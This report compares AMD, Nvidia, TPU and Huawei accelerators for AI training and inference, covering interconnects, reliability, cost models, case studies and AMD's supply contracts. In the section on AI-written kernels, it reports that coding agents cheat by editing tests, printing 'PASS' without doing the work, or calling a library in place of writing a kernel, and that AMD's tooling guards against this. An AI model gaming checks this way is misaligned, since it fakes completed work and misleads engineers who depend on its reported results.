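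The links inside a server differ too. In an MI300X server, every pair of chips has its own link of 64 gigabytes (GB) a second. A chip reaches its total of 448 GB a second only when it exchanges data with all seven others, and gets 64 when it exchanges data with just one. Nvidia's servers connect the chips through switches, so two chips can exchange data at their full speed. Most training software is written for servers with switches. On the MI300X, Anthony and colleagues made it a rule to split a model across all eight chips in a server or not to split it within the server at all.

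The speed of communication between servers depends heavily on message size. In an all-to-all exchange among 128 MI350X chips, Zhang and colleagues measured 46% of the theoretical bandwidth with one-megabyte messages and 94% with one-gigabyte messages. Training programs therefore combine many small corrections into one larger message. But if the messages are too large, the chips have fewer chances to send one result while they compute the next. The best size depends on the network, so engineers have to find it again on each new system. A copy of a model that fits in one server doesn't use this network while it generates an answer.

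### The scale-up domain

The network between chips matters more for the largest current models, many of which are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so every chip has to send tokens to every other chip and get results back at each layer.

Suppose N chips take part and each sends the same amount of data to every other one. If the scale-up domain holds d chips, a chip has N − 1 partners, of which d − 1 are in its own domain and N − d are outside. The share of traffic that leaves the domain is therefore

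(N − d) / (N − 1)

When 64 chips are split into domains of eight, 56 of the 63 other chips, or 89%, are outside any given chip's domain. A domain of 72 can hold all 64 chips, which reduces that share to zero.

The MI300X and the H100 both had domains of eight chips, so neither had an advantage here. Nvidia gained one with the GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip cabinet. AMD's MI350 series still had domains of eight, even in racks of 128 chips. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) noted in *AMD Advancing AI* that a rack of 64 H100s is likewise just eight separate servers. They put the speed between servers at 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, a second for each MI355X, against 900 GB a second inside Nvidia's cabinet, and concluded that all-to-all exchanges would be at least 18 times slower on the AMD chip.

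That factor is the ratio of the two link speeds. In the 64-chip example, if each chip sends 1 GB, the 0.89 GB that leaves an AMD server takes about 18 milliseconds. Sending the whole gigabyte within Nvidia's cabinet takes 1.1 milliseconds, so the AMD transfer takes about 16 times as long. A training run would slow down by less than this if the chips have enough computation to do while they communicate.

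A model that fits on eight chips avoids the problem, but large mixture-of-experts models do not, and inference loses much of its advantage for them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Spreading them over eight chips puts 32 on each chip, while spreading them over 64 puts four on each and leaves much more memory for users' conversations. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) note in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that leading AI companies already serve models this way, and that the first public instructions for doing it on AMD chips appeared only in January 2026. AMD's Helios has a 72-chip domain, which removes the difference in domain size.

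In Meta's comparison, its recommendation models trained about as fast on the MI350X as on the B200. That result doesn't measure this gap, because the B200s were in servers of eight and no run used more than 128 chips.

### Numerical differences

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Two correct kernels can therefore give slightly different answers. In training, each step starts from the result of the one before, so these differences build up over hundreds of thousands of steps. A team that sees its new run drift from the old one has to find out whether the cause is harmless rounding or a mistake that will spoil the model. To check, Meta trained tens of models on both suppliers' chips, and the training losses, which measure prediction error, agreed to within 0.3%.

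Chips also support different number formats. Some of Meta's models use TF32, a format that Nvidia's chips handle directly. AMD's MI350X emulates it with three 16-bit multiplications. One model ran 18% slower on the AMD chip, mostly for this reason. Newer models tend to use 16 bits or fewer, so this slowdown should shrink.

Inference is easier to check than training, because each answer starts from the same parameters and a team can compare the results with a standard test. Even so, Shan and colleagues found that one way of running DeepSeek-R1 on AMD chips scored about 80% on a set of school mathematics problems when it handled 64 requests at once, against 94% at every other load they tried. AMD attributed this to rare numerical cases in the kernels and had not fixed it by July 2026. An operator can find such a fault with a short test and avoid that setting. In training, the same kind of fault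 could affect the parameters before anyone noticed.

### Faults and restarts

If each chip stopped a run once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every four and a half hours. After each stop, the team has to find the fault, replace the machine, reload the last saved version of the model and repeat the work done since it was saved. In inference, a failed server takes down one copy of the model, and the other copies keep running.

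Engineers know how Nvidia's chips tend to fail and have tools for dealing with those failures. On a new chip, they have to learn this during the training run. Anthony and colleagues saw sudden jumps in their training loss about once a week and traced them to a single GPU that occasionally produced wrong numbers without reporting an error. Network links also reset themselves, which froze the whole run for one to three minutes. The team lengthened the software's time limit so that it wouldn't treat these pauses as crashes. They also made saving the model more than ten times faster, so they could save more often and lose less work at each restart.

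Meta also had silent errors, on a much larger fleet. Its engineers repeat a step and compare the results. If the results differ, all the chips in the server do the same calculation, and the chip whose result differs from the rest is faulty. Meta runs this check on new servers before they join a run, and it catches more than twice as many silent errors as AMD's own tool. The rate of training failures on the MI350X has fallen by more than half from its peak but was still approaching that of Meta's Nvidia fleet when Zhang and colleagues wrote.

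A supplier can lose later orders if its chips are unreliable. Shan and colleagues say that unreliable memory and poor software on the MI300X led Microsoft to skip AMD's next two chips. Chen and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Microsoft was ordering the MI355X in low volumes, so "skip" may be slightly too strong.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Using several kinds of chip takes continuing effort even after each one works. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed example from August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic was then serving Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and found three faults that overlapped in time.

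From 5 August, one of the faults sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the system shared out traffic made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The fault had nothing to do with the type of chip, and any company that keeps differently configured groups of servers could make the same mistake with a single supplier.

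The other two occurred on TPUs. On 25 August, Anthropic put a wrong configuration on its TPU servers, and Claude occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. Engineers can misconfigure any server, but each platform has its own settings and optimisations that they can get wrong.

The remaining fault came from Google's compiler for TPUs, XLA, and would not have occurred on another chip. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits because the TPU runs them faster that way. Parts of the program then got different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug. The compiler's quick method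 for finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. The error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic switched to an exact method that was slightly slower.

Two of the three faults came from adding TPUs, but they may not have caused most of the harm. Anthropic gave no percentages for them, and only the routing fault is known to have affected a large share of requests. Using several platforms also made all three faults harder to find, because users reported different symptoms at different rates. But it kept both TPU faults from reaching customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

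Testing is the work that continues after a move to another chip. Anthropic wants the same quality of answers from every platform, so it has to check each infrastructure change on all of them.

### When is a cheaper chip cheaper?

A buyer can put most of these obstacles into one calculation:

cost of useful work = total cost per chip / (peak speed × utilisation × uptime)

Total cost includes the chip's share of the servers, network, building and electricity over its life. Utilisation falls when kernels are slow or chips wait for data, and uptime falls when runs stop.

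Suppose that chip A costs 50 units, has a peak speed of 1.0 and reaches 40% utilisation. Its cost per unit of useful speed is then 50 / (1.0 × 0.40), or 125. Chip B costs 38 units and has a peak speed of 1.3. If uptime is equal, B is the better buy when its utilisation is above 38 / (1.3 × 125), or about 23%. If A is available 95% of the time and B 85%, that threshold rises to about 26%.

These numbers are close to real ones. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the MI355X cost 33% less to own and run than a B200 in an eight-chip server. The MI355X's peak speed at 16 bits is about 11% higher than the B200's. If the B200 reached 40% utilisation, the MI355X would break even at about 24%. The result could be quite different for a large mixture-of-experts model if the comparison were with a 72-chip cabinet, since time spent waiting for the network lowers utilisation.

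The formula leaves out the cost of porting the software, which a buyer pays once for each type of chip, however many it buys. If a unit is $1,000 and the port costs $20 million, the break-even point for chip B depends on the size of the fleet:

| Number of B chips | Porting cost per chip | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 units | 35.7% |
| 10,000 | 2 units | 24.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 units | 23.5% |

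With 1,000 chips, B has to run almost as efficiently as A to justify the port, but with 100,000 the work of porting hardly matters. This is one reason the companies that have gone furthest with alternatives to Nvidia are very large.

The formula leaves out some costs. A company that releases its model three months late because of a port may lose more than it saved on chips. Where electricity is scarce, work per watt can matter more than work per dollar. Meta found that the B200 did more work per watt but still preferred to add MI350X chips, because power was a small part of the total cost.

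### Shared software and AI-written kernels

Programming tools that work on several kinds of chip reduce the amount of code to port. PyTorch does this for the model, and Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, does it for many kernels. In Triton, the programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and the compiler arranges the threads for an Nvidia or AMD chip. JAX, a framework from Google, also lets the XLA compiler divide the calculation across many chips, which can be TPUs or GPUs.

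A program that runs on two chips may be fast on only one. Zhang and colleagues made two of Meta's Triton kernels 2.5 and 3.2 times faster on AMD's MI350X by changing settings such as block sizes to suit the hardware. A compiler's mistakes are also harder to find when it does more of the work, as Anthropic's trouble with XLA shows.

AI systems can now do much of the tuning. Meta's agents measure a kernel, look up remedies for its bottleneck in a library, rewrite the code, and test whether the new version is faster and gives the same numbers. In one case, the backward pass of an attention kernel took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. The agent found that many threads were adding to the same number and rewrote the kernel to avoid this. Its running time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, which made it 15% to 20% faster than on the B200, and the whole model trained 25% faster. Across dozens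 of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time about tenfold. This is the best evidence that AI makes it easier to move training to another chip, because the kernels came from models that Meta trains for its products.

The largest time saving so far is in inference. At AMD's July 2026 event, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that a single engineer had connected Claude to a rack of MI355X chips and told it to get the machine working (Fierce Network, *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*). In November, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reported that Claude wrote almost all the kernels and had prompt processing for one model running in about three days, a job that had previously taken up to 12 months. Prompt processing is the part of inference that reads the user's request, so the job involved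 no backward pass, optimiser or run on thousands of chips.

AMD uses agents in its own software development. In July it announced that it would work with Anthropic to optimise programs for its GPUs and use Claude to speed up work on ROCm. In August it released ROCm 10 with a set of tools for coding agents (Gibson, 2026, *AMD ROCm 10 adds AI-native developer experience*). One of AMD's agents, GEAK, rewrote a kernel and made a complete inference system on the MI355X 21.8% faster, according to Shan and colleagues.

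The agents also cheat. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's tools include protection against agents that edit the tests, print "PASS" without doing the work, or call a ready-made library instead of writing a kernel. The tools also had errors. GEAK at one point measured the old kernel instead of the agent's new one. Checking the results is now a considerable part of the work, and it requires many chips because each agent has to run its code on real hardware and one engineer may have dozens of agents. AMD's engineers did not have enough GPUs for this in mid-2026, and Shan and colleagues put the company's stable capacity for internal development at less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

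In the example above, agents that cut the cost of porting by 90% would lower the break-even point from 36% to 25% for the fleet of 1,000 chips, but would barely change it for the fleet of 100,000. Smaller buyers would therefore gain most from cheaper porting. Large buyers would gain more if agents also raised utilisation, but Nvidia's customers can use agents to tune their kernels too. Agents cannot enlarge a scale-up domain, and if a fault appears only after weeks on thousands of chips, they need a run of that length and size to find it.

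Reducing the work of porting will also help with AMD's next chip, the MI455X, which needs much of that work done again. It has a different instruction set from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32, like Nvidia's GPUs, so kernels tuned for groups of 64 need new versions. In July 2026, PyTorch had basic support for the MI455X but no automated tests running on it. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, has an instruction set very similar to Blackwell's, so Nvidia's customers can reuse more of their code.

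## What have training runs on chips other than Nvidia's shown?

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which shows that a company can train a frontier model, comparable to the best of its day, without Nvidia's chips. The evidence for AMD is more modest. Developers have trained complete language models on its hardware, but these were small, and most published tests used only a few servers. Chinese developers, who have the strongest reasons to leave Nvidia, have had mixed results with Huawei's chips.

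### SemiAnalysis's test of the MI300X

*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), published by SemiAnalysis in December 2024, was the most detailed early comparison. It described five months of running training code on AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's H100 and H200. SemiAnalysis used plain PyTorch code of the kind an ordinary researcher would write, and sent the code and results to both companies so that each could suggest fixes. AMD's engineers prepared a special build of their software for the test, while the Nvidia chips ran the public release of Nvidia's software without special tuning.

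The team first tested matrix multiplication, using matrix shapes from Meta's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At 16 bits the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations a second, 47% of its theoretical peak, while the Nvidia chips reached about 720 trillion, 73% of their lower peak. At 8 bits the MI300X reached about 990 trillion and the Nvidia chips about 1,280 trillion. Despite its higher theoretical peak, the MI300X was 14% slower at 16 bits and 22% slower at 8 bits.

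They then measured training speed on single servers with four models: a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT, Llama 3 8B, four layers of Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's chips were faster on all four, whether AMD's chips ran the public software or the special build. The gap was widest, at more than 2.5 times, where a model used an unusual attention pattern, as Mistral does, because the PyTorch feature for such patterns did not yet fully work on AMD chips. With two servers of each make, the H100s were 10% to 25% faster. When 32 chips added up their results over the network, the MI300X ran at half the H100's speed for the message sizes used in training.

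AMD also supplied a development build dated 21 December, the day before publication. With it, the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on the two Llama models at 16 bits, though it was still slower on the other two. So the processor could run at competitive speed, and the software was limiting it. Patel and colleagues still advised readers to judge AMD by its public release, since few users would spend five hours compiling unfinished code.

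SemiAnalysis's test is good evidence of what a customer without AMD's help would have experienced in 2024, but weaker evidence about a large AI company, which could have written its own kernels. The training comparisons between AMD and Nvidia used at most 16 chips of each make and measured only speed, so they couldn't show how often a long run would fail or whether the finished model would perform well. SemiAnalysis also used larger batches on the AMD chips, which slightly inflated their measured speed.

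AMD has since dealt with many of the faults. By the time of the article, it had fixed a bug that sent one of PyTorch's most common commands to the slower of AMD's two matrix libraries. Training with 8-bit numbers crashed when SemiAnalysis first tried it, but by late 2025 AMD had used it in a public benchmark. The need for hand-tuning lasted longer. Retuning a model had taken users an hour or two after each change to their code, and Zyphra, whose ZAYA1 model is described below, was still building tables of the best settings in 2025. The formula that Meta and AMD later developed removes much of that work.

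In April 2025, Patel, Chen and Nishball wrote in *AMD 2.0* that AMD had picked up its pace since the test. SemiAnalysis had originally given AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. By July 2026, Shan and colleagues saw a "great chance of success" if AMD could speed up production of its Helios cabinet and give its own programmers enough chips. But most of the progress they listed was in inference.

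### ZAYA1

Zyphra trained ZAYA1 entirely on AMD chips and AMD's Pollara network cards, and finished the base model in November 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, of which about 760 million are active for any one token. Zyphra trained it on 8 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, then on 4 trillion with more mathematics and code. It used another 1 trillion tokens while extending the length of text the model could handle, and 1.2 trillion more to improve the model's reasoning.

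Zyphra describes a cluster it built with IBM that had 128 servers and 1,024 MI300X chips. IBM provided the machines through its cloud and repaired faulty ones, while Zyphra's software monitored the run and could restart or replace a server automatically. AMD reports a larger cluster of 192 servers and 1,536 chips in a case study. Zyphra may have expanded the cluster between the early training and the later reasoning work.

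Zyphra reports "over 750 PFLOPs of real-world training performance" for the cluster, or 750 million billion operations a second, but this isn't ZAYA1's training speed. According to a footnote in AMD's press release, the test model was only a stack of simple layers, with no attention or experts, so its work was almost pure matrix multiplication. The figure is equivalent to about 730 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 56% of the MI300X's peak and well above what SemiAnalysis had measured for matrix multiplication a year earlier.

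A calculation suggests how far apart the two could be. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token, so ZAYA1's first 12 trillion tokens needed

6 × 0.76 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²² operations

At 750 PFLOPs that would take 20 hours. But Anthony and colleagues mention a fault that recurred about once a week, so the training must have taken much longer. They may have used only part of the cluster, or the real model may have run far more slowly than the simple one. They don't give the run's length or utilisation, so it's impossible to calculate what ZAYA1 would have cost on Nvidia chips.

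The team wrote one of its custom kernels for Muon, ZAYA1's optimiser, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The result is symmetric, so the kernel calculates one half and copies it into the other, which saves about half the arithmetic. The team reports that, apart from the kernels, the move to AMD chips was fairly easy. A basic version of Megatron, Nvidia's program for training large models, mostly worked without changes.

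The finished model, ZAYA1, is good for its size. It scored 40% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, against 42% for both Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. ZAYA1 has a new architecture and its own mix of training data, so its scores are weak evidence of the chips' speed. But numerical errors serious enough to spoil the training would have shown up in the scores.

ZAYA1's training run was too small to support the conclusion of Anthony and colleagues, who include AMD and IBM staff, that the hardware is "production-ready for frontier-scale training". Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta did in 2024 on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 700 times as many as training ZAYA1 on its first 12 trillion tokens. Even at its advertised speed, Zyphra's cluster would have needed about 19 months to train the Llama model.

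ZAYA1 fits in the memory of one MI300X, so for most of the training every chip held a full copy of the model and the chips only had to combine the updates they computed. A frontier model has to be split across many chips, with tokens moving between experts on different chips at every layer. Training ZAYA1 never tested that exchange, even though the model is a mixture of experts.

Before ZAYA1, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on an older AMD chip, the MI250X, and separately on Nvidia's A100. It reported in 2024 that the two versions had nearly the same test scores after 2 trillion tokens. Each run took about 8 × 10²² operations, more than ZAYA1's training on its first 12 trillion tokens. OLMo is better evidence than ZAYA1 that AMD chips produce models as good as those trained on Nvidia chips, because its two versions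 had nearly the same design and data.

### AMD and Nvidia chips in one run

Hu and colleagues joined a server of Nvidia H200s to a server of AMD MI325Xs and trained LLaMA-8B and Qwen2-7B for 500 steps each. They compared the training speed with that of each server alone.

The simplest way to connect the two groups was to pass all data through the servers' ordinary processors, but the extra copying made training much slower. The team wrote software that lets a chip of one make send data over the network directly to the memory of a chip of the other make. They also gave the Nvidia chips more of the model, 17 of LLaMA's 32 layers and 16 of Qwen's 28, so that neither group had to wait long for the other.

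The mixed run kept 98.2% of the Nvidia server's speed for LLaMA and 94.4% for Qwen. These figures only make sense per chip, because the mixed run used sixteen chips and the Nvidia server had eight. The mixed run was 0.9% faster than the AMD server for LLaMA and 2.3% faster for Qwen, which puts the AMD chips at about 97% and 92% of the H200's speed. If the two makes had worked together without any loss, the mixed run would have averaged about 99% and 96%. Mixing them therefore lowered speed by only one or two percentage points.

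The speed of the AMD server may be the more useful result. The MI325X was slightly slower than the H200, while the MI300X, which has the same processor, was much further behind on most of SemiAnalysis's tests in 2024. But the MI325X was slower despite having about a third more peak arithmetic throughput than the H200.

The error curves of the mixed and single-make runs almost overlapped. But the runs lasted only 500 steps, a tiny part of a real training run, and the model was split between AMD and Nvidia chips at only one point. A large cluster would have thousands of connections across that split and would need to keep running despite faults on both sides. Hu and colleagues think their method can support large-scale training, but they have shown it working only on two servers.

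### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a public benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long suppliers' systems take to train the same models to a set quality. Suppliers cannot win with fast but inaccurate arithmetic, because a model that learns badly never reaches the target. However, they can choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use, and their engineers tune each entry heavily.

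AMD had never published an MLPerf Training result when SemiAnalysis ran its test. AMD's first came in June 2025, for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adjusting a model that is already trained). A year later, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reported that the MI355X did the same job 3.5 times as fast as the MI300X had. Some of that gain came from software, since the MI355X itself had become 19% faster in about seven months.

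Eight of AMD's MI355X chips came within about 5% of eight Nvidia B200s in both fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and training Llama 3.1 8B. AMD did much of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Four bits alone weren't accurate enough for Llama 2 70B to reach the target, so the engineers switched to 8 bits partway through the run.

The June 2026 round also included AMD's first entries with more than one server, both for FLUX.1, a model that generates images. AMD used 64 MI325X chips for one and worked with Oracle on the other, which used 512 MI300X chips. The table compares AMD's largest entries with the fastest results on Nvidia chips, which come from Nvidia itself.

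| Test, June 2026 | AMD's largest entry | Nvidia's fastest entry |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 512 chips | 512 chips, 17.1 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 chips | 1,024 chips, 4.5 minutes |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 8 chips | 512 chips, 0.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | none | 8,192 chips, 7.1 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | none | 8,192 chips, 2.0 minutes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none | 512 chips, 7.4 minutes |
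| DLRM (recommendation) | none | 64 chips, 0.7 minutes |

AMD did not enter Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, the two tests closest to frontier training. Nobody entered a non-Nvidia chip in the two new mixture-of-experts tests, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark*. AMD's results are therefore strongest for single servers, where its chips don't need the large scale-up domain that the MI355X lacks.

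In the next round, in November 2026, Nvidia was again the only supplier with results on all seven tests. It used 10,240 GB300 chips for the fastest DeepSeek-V3 result (NVIDIA, 2026). On the same test, its new Vera Rubin system took 4.14 minutes with 1,024 chips, about half the time that 1,024 GB300s took. Vera Rubin was also the fastest on the six other tests. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1* for the German site Hardwareluxx, judged that Google kept pace.

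Even the largest MLPerf runs are short. Nvidia's June result for DeepSeek-V3 took two minutes and about 276 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train the original model, though on older and slower chips. MLPerf therefore measures how fast a tuned system trains a model and how well it scales, but not whether it can keep running for two months.

### Gemini on Google's TPUs

Google has published evidence of larger training runs on its own chips. According to its 2023 technical report, it trained the first Gemini models on TPU v4 and v5e chips, and spread the training of the largest, Gemini Ultra, over several data centres. For Gemini 2.5, in 2025, it used multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each. Two such pods have about 17 times as many chips as the cluster Zyphra described. Google also trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs, according to the model's November 2025 model card.

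The Gemini 2.5 report says that when some chips failed during these runs, Google kept training on the rest at about 97% of full speed while the failed ones recovered. The system also repeated about one step in 400 because of a suspected silent calculation error, and about 6% of those repeats involved a real hardware fault.

Google's Gemini models, trained on its own TPUs, are the clearest evidence that chips other than Nvidia's can train frontier models. But they don't show that a customer could do the same with a chip it had just bought. Google designs the TPU, the XLA compiler, the JAX framework, the data centres and the models. It has used TPUs since 2015, and its chip designers can ask the Gemini team what it will need years ahead. When a run fails, Google doesn't have to work out which company is responsible.

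Apple is closer to an ordinary customer because it didn't design the chips it used, though it wrote its training software on top of Google's JAX and XLA. In 2024 it reported training the larger language model for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on 8,192 TPU v4 chips and 6.3 trillion tokens. The model was capable enough for Apple's own products but did not compete with the best models of that year.

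### Claude on TPUs and Trainium

Anthropic trains frontier models and doesn't sell chips, so its experience is more relevant to other buyers. In October 2025 it said it divided its computing among Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and called Amazon its primary training partner. That month Amazon said Anthropic was using Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, to build and run Claude.

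These statements show that Anthropic uses Trainium for training as well as for answering requests, but they don't specify how much of any model it trained on each chip. The 2024 model card for Claude 3 names only Amazon's and Google's clouds, and both also rent out Nvidia GPUs. Different stages of a model's training can also run on different hardware. The public record is therefore less exact for Claude than for Gemini, and it doesn't show that Anthropic could do without Nvidia.

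Anthropic also had unusual help. In November 2024 it said it was working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future generations of Trainium. Its engineers were writing low-level kernels for the chip and contributing to Amazon's Trainium software. Both Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Anthropic's experience shows that an AI developer can train on a chip it didn't design if it has excellent kernel engineers and the chip's designers treat it as their most important customer.

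### DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend chips

US export rules have barred Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips since 2022, and the Chinese government has pressed them to use domestic ones. The main alternative is Huawei's Ascend.

DeepSeek had trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for R1's successor. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on the chips. The sources described unstable hardware, slower links between chips and weaker software than Nvidia's. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. These problems and slow data labelling contributed to a delay in the model's release.

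DeepSeek has not confirmed the story, but it is plausible. The reported faults are the ones that affect training most, and DeepSeek's engineers are among the best at tuning Nvidia hardware. If they failed even with Huawei's staff on site, engineering skill alone was not enough to train on Huawei's chips in 2025.

Huawei did better with its own models. In 2025 it described training Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. That took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 200 times as many as ZAYA1's first 12 trillion tokens. Huawei also trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends. Utilisation was above 50% for the first model but 30% for the second, which needs much more communication between chips. As with Gemini, the company that trained the models also designed the chips. The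 figures are Huawei's own, but the two runs are the best evidence that Ascend can train a large model.

Developers outside Huawei have since gone further with its Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator it said was trained entirely on Huawei chips. Training an image generator takes far less computation than training a leading language model, so this doesn't show that Zhipu could train its main models on Huawei chips. iFlytek, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, trains its Spark language models on Huawei hardware.

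In February 2026 Reuters quoted a single unnamed senior US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export rules did not allow it to buy. If the claim is true, DeepSeek preferred Nvidia's chips despite the export rules and political pressure to use alternatives.

### Has anyone trained a frontier model on AMD?

By December 2026, no company had said publicly that it trained a frontier model mainly on AMD chips. Leading developers seldom disclose which hardware they used, so such a run could have gone unannounced. That would be surprising, though, because AMD would benefit greatly from the publicity and has promoted much smaller runs.

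Meta is the most experienced candidate for training large language models on AMD chips. It already trains production models on the MI350X, but most of those rank posts and advertisements. According to Shan and colleagues, most of the MI455 chips Meta has ordered are also for recommendation work, in a special version with half the compute dies and half the memory stacks of the standard chip. They say TBD Lab, the Meta team that builds its largest language models, has no interest in that version.

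The standard MI455X, in the Helios cabinet, is the first AMD product with a scale-up domain as large as Nvidia's, and so the first well suited to training a large mixture-of-experts model. AMD began shipping it in volume only in the third quarter of 2026. A company that received its cabinets then would have had to install them, port its software and train for several months, which leaves little chance of finishing a model by December.

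## What do AMD's gigawatt contracts commit each side to?

Under its contracts since October 2025, AMD could supply OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic with up to 14 gigawatts (GW) of accelerators, but the firm orders it has disclosed total only 2 GW. The customers can decide on the rest later. To encourage OpenAI and Meta to keep buying, AMD promised each of them up to 160 million of its shares, almost a tenth of the company, for a cent a share.

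The contracts measure chip orders by the electrical power the chips draw, because a data centre's power supply limits how many it can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and can run several hundred thousand of AMD's current chips.

### The MI455X and the Helios cabinet

AMD's first deliveries under these contracts are MI450 series chips, mainly the MI455X. AMD (2025) announced that each chip would have up to 432 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 20 TB a second, compared with 288 GB and 8 TB a second for the MI355X. The memory is HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, in 12 stacks around the processor.

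Helios joins 72 of these chips in one liquid-cooled cabinet, along with AMD's CPUs and network cards. The chips exchange data through UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, which Helios runs over Ethernet. They can read each other's memory without going through a CPU. Together they have 31 TB of memory, more than 13 times as much as a server with eight MI355X chips.

AMD built Helios to get rid of the eight-chip scale-up domain, which made its earlier servers slow at running large mixture-of-experts models. When 144 chips exchange data evenly, domains of eight send 95% of the traffic over the slower network between servers. Two Helios cabinets send 50% over that network, and a model that fits in one cabinet doesn't need it. Helios also makes that network faster by allowing each chip up to three 800-gigabit-a-second network cards, for a total of 300 GB a second, six times the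 speed of the MI355X servers described earlier.

Building a whole cabinet also meant designing its power supply, cooling and cabling, which AMD's customers or their server makers used to do. AMD bought a server company, ZT Systems, for this expertise. AMD says it based the cabinet on an open design from Meta.

At the launch in July 2026, AMD (2026) advertised "leadership across all dimensions", including arithmetic and the speed of the links. Lisa Su made similar claims to analysts in November, according to a Chinese translation of the call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD does lead in memory capacity, with 50% more than the 288 GB Nvidia announced for each of its Rubin chips. Su's claim to lead in memory bandwidth is doubtful, because Nvidia announced 22 TB a second for Rubin in January 2026, slightly more than AMD's original figure. The claim holds only if one of the companies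 has since changed its specification.

Even correct specifications don't show how much of the hardware's speed a program can use, as SemiAnalysis found when it tested the MI300X. Su told analysts that the first Helios deployments performed very strongly, but she gave no figures. No outside laboratory seems to have published a test of Helios by early December 2026.

### Firm orders and options

The table separates what each customer has agreed to buy from what it may buy later.

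| Customer and date | Firm part | Optional or planned part | First deliveries | Warrant or investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 1 GW | up to 5 GW more | second half of 2026 | warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta, February 2026 | 1 GW | up to 5 GW more | second half of 2026 | warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares; AMD is also buying $1 billion of Meta's shares |
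| Anthropic, July 2026 | not known | up to 2 GW in all | first half of 2027 | AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |
| Oracle, October 2025 | not known | 50,000 chips, then more from 2027 | third quarter of 2026 | none announced |
| Microsoft | not known | not known | first cabinets running by November 2026 | none announced |

OpenAI's commitment to the first gigawatt is binding, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator. OpenAI can buy the chips itself or through "authorized purchasers", presumably cloud companies that would run them on its behalf. Adding up AMD's announced deals could therefore count some chips twice. For example, if Oracle bought some of its 50,000 chips to serve OpenAI, they could count towards both deals. Neither company has said whether they do.

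Meta's binding commitment is for the first "gigawatt equivalent", a term that AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) doesn't define. The first deployment will use the smaller chip that AMD customised for Meta, which should draw less power than the standard one. The companies may therefore be counting computing capacity rather than watts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the purchase as "efficient inference compute" in AMD (2026).

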